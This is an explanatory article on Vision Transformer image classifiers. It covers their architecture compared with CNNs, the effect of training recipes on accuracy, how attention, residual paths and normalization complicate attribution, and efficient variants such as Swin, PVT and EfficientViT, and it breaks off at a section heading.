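# Vision Transformers as Image Classifiers and the Need to Debug and Verify Their Decisions

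## From convolutional networks to image patches

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and processing them as a sequence, much as a language model processes the words of a text. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2020 as an alternative to the convolutional network (CNN), the standard image model of the 2010s. ViTs now classify pathology slides, detect forged faces and encode images for multimodal chatbots. People who rely on these models will eventually want to know which parts of an image produced a prediction, why a prediction was wrong, or whether a small change to the image could overturn a correct one. The methods for answering these questions depend on the model's internal design, which is easiest to understand by comparison with a CNN's.

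### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, has three values for every pixel, or 150,528 in all. The classifier returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k), and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The classifier cannot give an answer outside the list, so one with only the classes "cat" and "dog" divides all its probability between them even when the picture shows a giraffe. Training adjusts the model's weights over many labelled examples so that the correct class receives a higher probability.

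Most of the accuracy figures below refer to ImageNet, a benchmark with about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of validation images whose label matches the model's highest-scoring class.

A convolutional network computes its logits through layers of small filters. A filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. One filter might respond to vertical edges, another to a change from green to red. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, so it can respond to combinations such as corners or stripes. Each value in a deeper layer also depends on a wider region of the image. With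 3 by 3 filters, two layers cover 5 by 5 pixels and three cover 7 by 7. Between some layers the network shrinks the grid, for example by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, which widens the region further. At the end, many convolutional networks average each feature map into a single number, and a last linear layer computes the logits as weighted sums of these numbers.

This design assumes locality and translation equivariance. Locality means that each filter response depends only on a small neighbourhood, so nearby pixels combine first and distant ones only many layers later. Translation equivariance means that when the input shifts, the feature map shifts with it, so F(T(x)) = T(F(x)) for a convolution F and a shift T. A cat's ear in the top left corner and the same ear in the bottom right produce the same response in different places, because the same weights pass over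 both. Equivariance differs from invariance, which means that the output stays the same when the input shifts. The final averaging pushes a CNN towards invariance, but the shrinking steps keep most CNNs from reaching it exactly.

Machine learning researchers call such built-in assumptions inductive biases. These biases restrict what the model can compute but reduce the data it needs, since it does not have to relearn what an ear looks like at every position.

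### Attention over patches

The Transformer was introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Its core operation is self-attention, in which each token (a vector that stands for one piece of the input) takes a weighted average of information from the other tokens. Self-attention pairs every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. With one token per pixel, an image of 224 by 224 pixels would have 50,176 tokens and about 2.5 billion pairs in every layer.

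*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) lists the main earlier attempts to reduce this computation. Some restricted attention to a neighbourhood around each pixel or to single rows and columns, which saved computation in theory but needed complicated engineering to run fast on real hardware. Another group used full attention on patches of 2 by 2 pixels, which worked only for small images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues made the patches larger. At 16 by 16 pixels, the same image becomes 196 patches and 38,416 pairs, and an almost unmodified language Transformer can process it.

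The Vision Transformer gives up most of the CNN's assumptions about images. Self-attention connects all patches from the first layer, and only the division into patches and an adjustment for changes of resolution build the image's two-dimensional structure into the architecture. The model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

Whether that matters depends on the amount of training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on ImageNet alone without strong regularization (measures that keep a model from memorizing its training examples), the ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size. A ResNet is a widely used CNN in which each block adds its output to its input. The Large ViT also did worse than the smaller Base model when both were trained on ImageNet alone. The group also trained models on random subsets of JFT-300M, an in-house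 Google collection of 303 million labelled images. A small ViT did much worse than a ResNet-50 with 9 million images but better with 90 million or more. The group concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

Their largest model, ViT-H/14 (Huge, with patches of 14 by 14 pixels), reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet after pretraining on JFT-300M. BiT-L, a very large ResNet pretrained on the same data, had reached 87.54%, and another CNN, Noisy Student, had reached 88.5%. The ViT's improvement on the accuracy record was therefore small. Its saving in computation was more significant, since pretraining took 2,500 TPUv3-core-days, compared with 9,900 for BiT-L. One TPUv3-core-day is one day of computation on one core of Google's third-generation AI chip. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cautioned that training schedule, optimizer and weight decay affect efficiency as well as architecture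 does. In a more controlled comparison on JFT, they still found that ViTs needed between a quarter and half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same average accuracy over five datasets.

### Data-efficient, hierarchical and hybrid designs

Few laboratories had 303 million labelled images. Within months, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, showed that much of this data requirement came from how the model was trained. Their DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B, the Base model, and was trained only on ImageNet. It reached 83.1% accuracy at a resolution of 384 pixels, compared with 77.9% for the original training at the same resolution. Pretraining took 53 hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The gain came from heavy data augmentation (random crops, blends and erasures that multiply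 the effective number of examples) and from careful training settings. For example, replacing the optimizer AdamW with the older SGD during pretraining cut accuracy at 224 pixels from 81.8% to 74.5%.

Touvron and colleagues also used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. CNN teachers worked better than a Transformer teacher. A student taught by a CNN with 80.0% accuracy reached 82.7%, while one taught by DeiT-B, which had 81.8% accuracy, reached only 81.9%. They think the student probably picks up some of the CNN's inductive bias through the teacher's labels. Their CNN and the undistilled DeiT had similar error rates, 17.1% and 18.2%, but chose different classes on 13.3% of the images.

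A second difficulty was resolution. DeiT is a plain ViT: it keeps one patch grid and global attention throughout, so its cost climbs steeply for large images. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, built a hierarchical ViT instead. It starts with small patches of 4 by 4 pixels and computes attention only inside windows of 7 by 7 patches. After each stage it merges every 2 by 2 group of neighbouring patches into one, so the grid shrinks as it does in a CNN. For a grid of h by w patches, vectors of length C and windows of M by M patches, the two kinds of attention cost

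- global attention: 4hwC² + 2(hw)²C
- window attention: 4hwC² + 2M²hwC

The difference in computation comes from the second term. In the first stage, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 3,136 patches, and each interacts with the 49 patches in its window, including itself, instead of all 3,136, a 64-fold reduction. Windows alone would cut the image into isolated blocks, so every other layer shifts them by half a window. In the smallest model, Swin-T, the shift raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.2% to 81.3%, compared with 79.8% for a DeiT that uses a similar amount of computation. Swin also drops the class token, the extra token that the original ViT uses for its prediction, and averages the final patch tokens instead. Some explanation methods need a class token, so they do not apply to Swin.

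Local windows and a shrinking grid brought much of the CNN's design into the Transformer. Hybrids went further by combining CNN and Transformer components in one model. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already fed a CNN's feature maps into a ViT, which helped a little at small computing budgets but made no difference for larger models. Later hybrids such as MobileViT are designed for phones and other small devices.

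In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) asked the reverse question of how far a CNN could get by borrowing from Transformers. They started from a ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet and changed one thing at a time. A Transformer-style training recipe alone raised accuracy to 78.8%. Redistributing the layers over the stages raised it to 79.4%, and a first layer that cuts the image into patches raised it to 79.5%. Wider layers with separate filters for each channel brought it to 80.5%. A preparatory change then lowered accuracy, but larger filters of 7 by 7 recovered the loss and brought it to 80.6%. Several small changes to activation and normalization layers, and separate layers for shrinking the grid, brought it to 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for Swin-T. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, contains no attention. Its largest version reached 87.8%, and at a resolution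 of 384 pixels ConvNeXt-B processed 95.7 images per second against 85.1 for Swin-B on the same hardware.

### Architecture, data and recipe

ConvNeXt, at the end of that series, is 5.9 points more accurate than the original ResNet-50, and 2.7 of those points came from the training recipe. Anyone who had compared the 76.1% ResNet with Swin-T would have credited the whole difference to attention. The same confusion works in the other direction, as the following table shows for a single Transformer architecture, ViT-B/16 at 384 pixels.

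| Pretraining data | Recipe | ImageNet top-1 | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images | original ViT | 77.9% | Touvron and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images | DeiT, without distillation | 83.1% | Touvron and colleagues |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million images | original ViT | 84.0% | Liu, Lin and colleagues |
| JFT-300M, 303 million images | original ViT | 84.15% | Touvron and colleagues |
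| ImageNet-21k, 14 million images | AugReg, a later recipe | 85.4% | Liu, Mao and colleagues |

The spread is 7.5 points with no change of architecture, and a better training recipe on 14 million images beat the original one on 303 million. The gap between architectures is much smaller when size and computation match. Liu, Mao and colleagues built a version of ConvNeXt without the shrinking grid, so that it resembled a plain ViT in everything except attention. It scored 79.7% against the ViT's 79.8% in the small size and 82.0% against 81.8% in the base size, and both scored 82.6% in the large size. For ImageNet accuracy, the choice between attention and modern convolution seems to matter much less than how the model was trained.

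Some recent work controls for this from the start. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) compares efficient designs that have about the same number of parameters, the same training data and the same teacher. Most comparisons, however, use whatever trained models their developers have released. These models differ in several respects at once, so a finding that "ViTs" are more robust or harder to explain than "CNNs" may reflect differences between two particular training runs.

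### Backbones in 2025 and 2026

ViTs have become the usual choice. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, describe them as the architectures that "now dominate computer vision". The original ViT was pretrained on labelled images and then fine-tuned as a classifier, whereas a typical ViT today is a general-purpose encoder, or backbone, that turns an image into a set of vectors for many later tasks.

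A prominent example is Meta's DINOv3, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues trained by self-supervision, without human labels (*DINOv3*, 2025). The main model is a ViT with 7 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as ViT-H/14, and its training set held 1.689 billion images, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026). ImageNet accuracy hardly separates the best encoders any more. Siméoni and colleagues describe a plateau in recent years and report that their model performs comparably on whole-image tasks to encoders that learned from images with captions. It has a clear advantage on tasks that need an answer for every region, such as outlining objects.

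A developer can turn such an encoder into a classifier by freezing it and training a single linear layer on its output. DINOv3 came with a trained ImageNet layer only for the 7-billion-parameter model, so *CanViT* (2026) trained such layers for the five smaller ViTs. This affects debugging because a fault may be in the linear layer that the developer trained or in the frozen encoder, which somebody else trained on data the developer may never have seen.

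Applications follow the same pattern. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) uses features from four ViTs pretrained on tissue images, with 22 million to 1.1 billion parameters, to determine how a laboratory preserved a sample. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) uses encoders including frozen ViTs and a ConvNeXt to detect people who hold a photograph or mask up to a face-recognition camera. Detecting AI-generated images is another use, with mixed success so far. In *TAP into the Patch Tokens* (2026), a DINOv3 encoder averaged 78% accuracy across five image generators but reached only 65% on images from one of them, Flux.

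Encoders also provide the visual input of multimodal language models, but ImageNet-style accuracy is a weak guide to how well they work there. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Tang and colleagues trained all 210 pairings of 70 encoders with three language models. The accuracy of a linear classifier on top of the encoder correlated only moderately with the performance of the finished system, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.59, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) matched the encoders' pretraining data and resolution and found that higher ImageNet accuracy went with worse results in the combined system within two families, plain ViTs and the hierarchical MaxViTs.

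Direct comparisons of ViTs and CNNs in 2025 and 2026 mostly favour ViTs, with exceptions. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) reports how well eight encoders pretrained on captioned images classify events in a fibre-optic sensor's signal. With 128 labelled examples per class, every ViT beat every ResNet. The gap narrowed as examples increased, and with fewer than eight per class no ranking was meaningful. In *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026), DINOv3 features beat a ResNet-50 on average, but the smallest DINOv3 tested was roughly level with I3D, an older CNN for video. In *An uncertainty-aware framework for data-efficient multi-view animal pose estimation* (2025), pretrained ViTs beat a ResNet-50 at tracking the body parts of mice and chickadees, but not flies. The ResNet had the advantage of pretraining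 on animal images, while the ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet. All three comparisons vary the pretraining along with the architecture, so they are better evidence about which released model to pick than about the effect of attention itself.

CNNs remain competitive where data or computing power is short. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) summarizes the usual finding in the literature, which is that CNNs do better when training starts from scratch or pretraining data is limited. CNNs also remain a normal option on small devices. The four encoders tested for robot control in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) include a CNN with 5 million parameters, a hybrid with 11 million and a ViT with 93 million. Meta distilled DINOv3 into ConvNeXts as well as into smaller ViTs. The base-sized ConvNeXt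 has 89 million parameters, the base-sized ViT has 86 million, and both share a teacher, so they are an unusually well-matched pair for testing whether a fault or an explanation method depends on the architecture.

### Explanation, debugging and verification

Accuracy is an average over a test set, so it does not explain any single prediction. Nishankar and colleagues argue that it is not enough in high-stakes uses, because people have to inspect and justify individual decisions. Three kinds of work address this, and they are easy to confuse because some tools are used in more than one.

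Explaining a prediction means identifying what the model's output depended on. The usual method is an attribution map, which gives each pixel or patch a score meant to reflect how much it contributed to the prediction for one image. A map is faithful to the degree that it matches what the output actually depends on. A map can look convincing and still be unfaithful, for instance if it highlights a dog when removing the dog hardly changes the model's score.

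Debugging means finding and correcting the cause of a wrong prediction, or of a correct prediction that the model reached in the wrong way. The cause may lie in the labels, the choice of training images, the preprocessing or the weights. An attribution map does not show any of these directly, but it can suggest a possible cause. Testing that diagnosis means removing the supposed cause and checking whether the fault disappears on new images.

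Verification, in the strict sense, means proving that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set S. For a single image x, the property is often that the prediction stays the same, meaning that for every x′ in S the highest logit belongs to the same class as for x. Such a proof for one image is called a certificate. Testing examples cannot replace it. If each of the 150,528 values in an image may go up by one step, go down by one step or stay the same, there are 3 to the power of 150,528 possible images, and a million failed attempts to change the prediction leave nearly all of them unexamined.

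Suppose a face-recognition system accepts a printed photograph as a live person. An attribution map might give its highest scores to the patches along the edge of the picture, which explains the decision if the map is faithful. A developer who follows this hint might discover that all the printed photographs in the training set had a white paper border, so the model learned to detect prints by the border and accepts prints without one. To complete the debugging, the developer would add borderless prints to the training set, retrain the model and test it again. A verifier applied to the faulty model and the same photograph might correctly prove that changing each pixel value by at most one step never alters the decision, even though the decision is wrong.

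## How a Vision Transformer turns patches into a class

Finding out which patches produced a prediction requires knowing what the model does with them. ViT-B/16, the Base model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, is a convenient example because most later ViTs are variations on it. It has 12 layers and 86 million weights, and represents each token as 768 numbers. Suppose a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes receives a photograph of a cat, 224 by 224 pixels.

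### From pixels to tokens

The model cuts the photograph into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so flattening it gives a list of 768 numbers. A learned matrix E turns this list into a token. In the Base model the token also happens to have 768 numbers, while in the Large model it has 1,024. Each number in the token is a weighted sum of the patch's pixel values, and the same weights apply to every patch. In the Base model, this step is therefore identical to a convolution with 768 filters of 16 × 16 pixels that moves 16 pixels at a time.

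Dosovitskiy and colleagues write the input to the first layer as

z₀ = (x_class; x₁E; x₂E; … ; x₁₉₆E) + E_pos

where x₁ to x₁₉₆ are the flattened patches and the semicolons stack the tokens as rows of a table. The first row, x_class, is the class token. Training sets its 768 values, which are the same for every image, so at this stage it holds no information about the cat. E_pos is a table of position embeddings, with one learned row for each of the 197 tokens.

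Only the position embeddings make the model sensitive to the order of the patches. Without them, shuffling the 196 patches would not change the prediction. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 without position embeddings and tested it by fitting a linear classifier to five labelled images per class. It reached 61.4% on ImageNet, compared with 64.2% for the normal model. Embeddings designed for a two-dimensional grid did no better than the normal ones, at 64.0%. Removing the position embeddings lowered accuracy by less than three points, so most of the model's accuracy comes from the contents of the patches. In the normal model, training gives similar position embeddings to patches that are near each other or in the same row or column.

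Up to this point, the effect of a pixel is easy to trace, since changing one in patch 57 changes only token 57. However, changing a patch's pixels, even to solid black, cannot remove its token, which still contains a position embedding and takes part in every later step.

### Self-attention in one head

Each of the 12 layers has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by an MLP block, which processes every token separately. The attention block consists of 12 heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token x_i (after a normalization step described below) by three learned matrices:

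- query: q_i = x_i W_Q
- key: k_i = x_i W_K
- value: v_i = x_i W_V

All three results have d = 64 numbers, a twelfth of the token's 768. Implementations usually add a learned constant, the bias, to each. The head then computes, for every pair of tokens i and j,

- the score s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d
- the attention weight a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)
- the output o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

The dot in the first line means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Dividing by √d, here 8, keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. The second line is the same softmax that turns logits into probabilities, so the weights for each receiving token i are positive and add up to one. The sum over m includes all 197 tokens. In the last line, token i receives a weighted average of the values of all tokens, including its own.

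To combine the heads, the model joins their 12 outputs into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by another learned matrix, W_O. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) point out in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* that the result is still a sum with one term per source token. Token j adds Σ_h a_ij^h v_j^h W_O^h to token i, where h numbers the heads and W_O^h is the slice of W_O for head h. If we take the attention weights as given, we can therefore calculate exactly what each token contributed within one attention block.

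### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows why that proviso matters. It has a class token, two patches and a single head with d = 2. The class token's query is (2, 1). The keys are (0, 0) for the class token, (1, 1) for patch 1 and (1, 0) for patch 2. Patch 1 scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / √2 = 2.12, patch 2 scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / √2 = 1.41, and the class token itself scores 0. The exponentials of these scores are 8.34, 4.11 and 1. Dividing each by their total gives the weights in the table below.

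To turn this into a class, we assume W_O leaves the output unchanged, ignore normalization and the MLP, and define the "cat" logit as the class token's first number minus its second.

| Source | Score | Weight | Value | Added to the "cat" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0 | 0.074 | (1, 0) | 0.07 |
| Patch 1 | 2.12 | 0.620 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Patch 2 | 1.41 | 0.306 | (3, 0) | 0.92 |

The head's output is 0.074 × (1, 0) + 0.620 × (2, 2) + 0.306 × (3, 0) = (2.23, 1.24). The model adds this to the class token's previous state, say (0.5, 0), and gets (2.73, 1.24). The "cat" logit is 1.49.

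Patch 1 adds nothing to the logit, because its value vector has equal entries that cancel out. A picture of the attention weights would not reveal this, because it leaves out the value vectors. It would show patch 1 as the brightest, with twice the weight of patch 2.

Removing patch 1 raises the "cat" logit from 1.49 to 3.11. The softmax redistributes the patch's weight, so the weights of the class token and patch 2 rise to 0.196 and 0.804. When patch 1 is present, it therefore lowers the logit by 1.62, because it draws weight away from patch 2. Its importance can correctly be given as 0.62, zero or −1.62, depending on whether importance means its weight, its direct contribution or the effect of its presence on the logit. The same competition between tokens for weight makes it difficult to bound the output of attention in a formal proof.

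### 5.6 million weights

In ViT-B/16, each attention head computes a weight for every ordered pair of its 197 tokens, or 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads each, so it computes 144 × 38,809 = 5,588,496 weights per image. A few lines of code can save all of them. They are a complete record of how much each token drew from every other, but they do not explain the decision, partly because they omit the value vectors.

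Attention mixes information between tokens. In the first layer, token 57 is a transformed copy of patch 57. After that layer it also contains information from other tokens, so a large attention weight on token 57 in the second layer may reflect information from the opposite corner of the image. How far information moves varies by head. Dosovitskiy and colleagues calculated the average distance, weighted by attention, between the receiving patch and the patches it drew from, over 128 images. Even in the lowest layers, some heads drew on most of the image while others stayed close to the receiving patch. In the second half of the network, most heads drew from widely across the image.

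In an early layer of a CNN, the filters are small, so each value depends only on a known square of pixels. After the first attention block of a plain ViT, a value can depend on any pixel in the image. Attention rollout estimates this mixing by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers together, but it leaves out the value vectors.

Most of the computation in the twelfth layer has no effect on the class, because the model uses only the final class token for its prediction and ignores the updates to the other 196 tokens. The attention weights that directly affect the prediction in this layer are the ones the class token uses to collect information. There are 197 of these in each of the 12 heads, or 2,364 in total. People usually plot these weights, but the tokens they refer to have already been through 11 layers of mixing.

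### Residual paths, MLPs and normalization

The complete layer, for layers ℓ = 1 to 12, is

- z′_ℓ = z_{ℓ−1} + MSA(LN(z_{ℓ−1}))
- z_ℓ = z′_ℓ + MLP(LN(z′_ℓ))

Here z_{ℓ−1} is the table of tokens that enters the layer, MSA is the multi-head self-attention described above, and LN is layer normalization. The "z +" at the start of each line is the residual connection, as in a ResNet.

Residual connections help a patch token keep its identity. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2021) compared the size of each block's output with the size of the input that bypasses the block. The paper used LayerScale, which multiplies each block's output by learned factors that start close to zero. In a 36-layer ViT with LayerScale, the output averaged about 20% of the size of the bypassing input. A token in a middle layer may therefore still carry much information about its own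 patch. But residual connections also increase the number of routes information can take. It can pass through or around each of the 24 blocks in ViT-B/16, which gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations, even before counting the choice of heads and tokens. An attention map shows none of the information that goes around the blocks.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that the layer applies to each token in turn:

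MLP(x) = GELU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the token from 768 to 3,072 numbers and W₂ reduces it to 768 again, while b₁ and b₂ are biases. Between the two matrices, the GELU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones towards zero. The matrices hold about two thirds of a layer's weights. The MLP moves nothing between tokens, but it complicates tracing because it is not additive. Suppose one of the 3,072 units outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't, and two patches each contribute 0.6 to that input. Together they produce an output of 0.2, but either one alone would produce nothing. Removing either patch therefore removes the whole 0.2, so crediting each with the effect of its removal counts the same output twice. Any rule for dividing the 0.2 between them is a convention.

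Layer normalization raises a similar problem. For each token, it subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies and shifts each number by learned amounts. Because the standard deviation depends on all the numbers in the token, a large vector added by one patch shrinks the contributions of all the others. Doubling every number in a token doesn't change the normalized result, so twice as much evidence in the same proportions has the same effect.

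Normalization also affects the class token differently from the patch tokens, even though the same learned weights apply to both. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni et al., 2026) measured the similarity in direction between the class token and the patch tokens over 1,000 images. The normalization before attention reduced this similarity in every model examined, and made it negative in DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3) and the supervised classifier DeiT-III. This is possible because some entries are large only in patch tokens and others only in the class token, so the learned weights can amplify one kind and suppress the other. A contribution that is large in the raw token can therefore be small in the normalized token that attention uses.

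### Information that flows back into the patches

Attention moves information from the patch tokens to the class token and back. Every patch token puts some weight on the class token, because softmax never makes that weight exactly zero. Information that the class token has collected from patches showing a cat can therefore end up in the token of a patch showing only wall.

*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) traces this route through DINOv2-L on 100 photographs with known object outlines. It focuses on "rogue" patches, defined as background patches that receive more of the class token's attention in the last layer than any patch of the object. Around layers 13 to 15, these patches began to attend heavily to the class token, with a weight of up to 0.40. Their vectors grew much longer from about layer 17, and the class token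 began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20.

The order of events is consistent with the backward flow causing the rest, but does not prove it. Ma and colleagues therefore capped the weight that patches could put on the class token and repeated the measurement. Lower caps produced shorter rogue vectors. Blocking the flow completely cut their average length by 76.3%, from 523 to 124, while the length of ordinary patch vectors changed by less than 10%. The share of the class token's attention that went to rogue patches fell from 0.286 to 0.115, although the cap did not apply to the class token's own weights. Some of the length remained, so the backward flow is one cause among others. Someone who looks only at the last layer of such a model would see strong attention on a patch of wall and might conclude that the wall was evidence for the class.

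### The readout

After the twelfth layer, the model normalizes the class token and multiplies it by a matrix with one column of 768 weights per class to produce the 1,000 logits. Fine-tuned models use this linear head, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a head with one hidden layer during pretraining.

Because of the residual connections, the final class token before normalization is the sum of its starting value and 24 additions, one from each block. If every addition could be split by patch, the logit would be a sum of patch contributions, and explaining it would take only simple arithmetic. According to Jeanneret and colleagues, attention prevents this by mixing patches, and so does the MLP because it is nonlinear. They built the Hindered Transformer (HiT) to avoid both problems. Its patches pass through the MLPs but receive nothing from each other through attention, and its class token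 collects information from the patches but skips the MLPs. This design makes the class score a sum over patches and layers.

HiT's design lowers accuracy. HiT-B reached 75.0% on ImageNet, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B and 83.6% for the later DeiT-III, from which HiT takes most of its training recipe. HiT-B also needed to average neighbouring tokens between some layers, which blurs the patches slightly, and without this step it reached only 71.5%. The comparison probably overstates the loss somewhat, since Jeanneret and colleagues think HiT was still improving when training ended. Still, a gap of six to nine points suggests that the steps that make a ViT hard to trace also contribute substantially to its accuracy.

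Newer plain ViTs keep the same sequence of steps. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the core design as largely unchanged since 2020 and tests which updates from language models carry over. Its model uses a simpler normalization that doesn't subtract the mean, and also normalizes queries and keys. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the patch's position, so the attention score reflects the offset between two patches. These rotations alone would not distinguish an image from one with its patches in mirrored order, so ViT-5 keeps the original position embeddings too. It also adds four registers, which are learned tokens that take part in attention but don't represent any patch. Registers reduce stray attention on background patches, but the information that passes through them can't be located on a map of the image. The Base model reached 84.2% accuracy,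 compared with 83.8% for DeiT-III.

### Pooling and late class tokens

A plain ViT can also average its final patch tokens, as Swin does. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first got very poor results with this method, which they traced to the learning rate. With a suitable rate, the average worked about as well as the class token.

Averaging makes the last step easier to trace. If y_i is the final, normalized token at position i, w_c the weights for class c, b_c a bias and N the number of tokens, the logit is

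logit_c = (1/N) Σ_i (w_c · y_i) + b_c

Each position contributes an exact share of the logit, as in a CNN that ends with an average. But these are positions in the last layer, where each y_i already contains information from the whole image. There is also no class token whose attention weights one could plot.

Touvron and colleagues chose a middle way in their model CaiT, which adds the class token only for the last two layers. They argue that the original ViT uses the same weights for two conflicting purposes, guiding the exchange of information between patches and summarizing the result for the classifier. In CaiT, the patches first go through the usual layers without a class token. In the last two layers, the class token collects information from the patch tokens, which stay fixed. Information therefore can't flow back from the class token to the patches, the route that Ma and colleagues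 studied. In each of these two layers, a head computes one weight per token instead of one per pair of tokens.

### Windows, merging and reduced keys

Swin divides a 224-pixel image into a 56 × 56 grid of patches, grouped into 64 windows. In the first layer, a patch can affect only the 49 patches in its own window, which covers 28 × 28 pixels. The next layer shifts the windows, so a new window can overlap four old ones and combine their contents. Liu and colleagues implement the shift by rolling the grid around its edges and blocking attention between patches that are not neighbours in the image. Instead of using position embeddings, Swin adds a learned number to each attention score that depends only on the offset between the two patches. In Swin-T, this raised accuracy from 80.1% to 81.3%.

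For the merging between stages, let a_{r,t} be the token in row r and column t. The merged token is

y_{r,t} = W (a_{2r,2t}; a_{2r+1,2t}; a_{2r,2t+1}; a_{2r+1,2t+1}) + b

The model joins the four tokens into one long vector, and the learned matrix W halves its length, from 384 to 192 numbers at the first merge of Swin-T. Three merges shrink the grid from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7, and each token then covers 32 × 32 pixels, or 64 of the original patches. The grid now fits into one window, so at this resolution attention in the last stage is global. Swin's early layers, by contrast, combine each patch only with nearby patches, much as a CNN's do.

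*Pyramid Vision Transformer* (PVT), by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2021), saves computation in a different way. Every patch keeps its own query, but the model merges the tokens into blocks before it computes keys and values. In the first stage, each block covers 8 by 8 patches, so the model compares 3,136 queries with only 49 keys. A patch can draw on the entire image from the first layer, but each attention weight now refers to a block of 32 by 32 pixels and cannot show which part of the block mattered. A variant in *PVT v2* (2021) averages the tokens down to a grid of the same size for every image, so the cost grows only in proportion to the number of patches.

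### Linear attention

The last variant removes the table of attention weights altogether. Cai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *EfficientViT*, replace the exponential in the softmax with a simpler measure of similarity, ReLU(q_i) · ReLU(k_j), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The output for token i becomes

o_i = Σ_j (ReLU(q_i) · ReLU(k_j)) v_j / Σ_j (ReLU(q_i) · ReLU(k_j))

Since ReLU(q_i) is the same in every term, it can move outside both sums. With vectors as rows and ᵀ turning a row into a column, this gives

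o_i = ReLU(q_i) (Σ_j ReLU(k_j)ᵀ v_j) / (ReLU(q_i) Σ_j ReLU(k_j)ᵀ)

The two remaining sums do not depend on i. The first is a d × d matrix and the second is a vector of d numbers. The head computes both once and reuses them for every query, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens instead of its square. Cai and colleagues found that this design ran 3.3 to 4.5 times as fast as softmax attention on a phone processor, with a similar amount of computation. It is still in use, for instance in *HSMLA* (2026).

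This computation never produces a weight for a pair of patches. A developer could calculate the weights afterwards from the queries and keys, but they would be less informative. In the worked example above, linear attention would give patches 1 and 2 weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Doubling the query to (4, 2) raises the softmax weight of patch 1 from 0.62 to 0.80, but the linear weights stay the same because the factor of two cancels. Linear attention therefore cannot concentrate sharply on a few patches. EfficientViT compensates with small convolutions that blend neighbouring queries, keys and values, so even a reconstructed weight would refer to a neighbourhood, not one patch.

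The table compares what a head computes in its first attention layer for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Model | Weights per head | What one weight connects |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 38,809 | any two of 197 tokens |
| Swin-T | 153,664 | two small patches in the same window |
| PVT | 153,664 | one small patch and a block of 64 |
| EfficientViT | none | – |

Tools that expect one square table of weights per layer, with a row for the class token, work only on the first of these models. However, the models' underlying operations have more in common than the table suggests. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reduces attention and merging in all four models to four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two image-dependent quantities, normalizations, and rearrangements. Shifting a window only rearranges tokens, so it can be traced exactly. Merging patches is essentially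 a linear map, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias. The products and normalizations are harder to trace, and ViT-B/16 already contains both. *HiLRP* uses this reduction to build relevance rules for both plain and hierarchical models. These rules pass a class score backwards through the network one operation at a time.

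## How Transformers and convolutional networks use evidence differently

In a plain ViT, any patch can influence any other from the first layer on, but the architecture does not determine how far a trained model spreads information or how many patches it needs for a prediction. Researchers have measured both. The first comparisons with CNNs, in 2021, found large differences. Later comparisons controlled more of the training and found that part of the difference came from the training recipe, the normalization layers or a CNN teacher.

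### How far information travels

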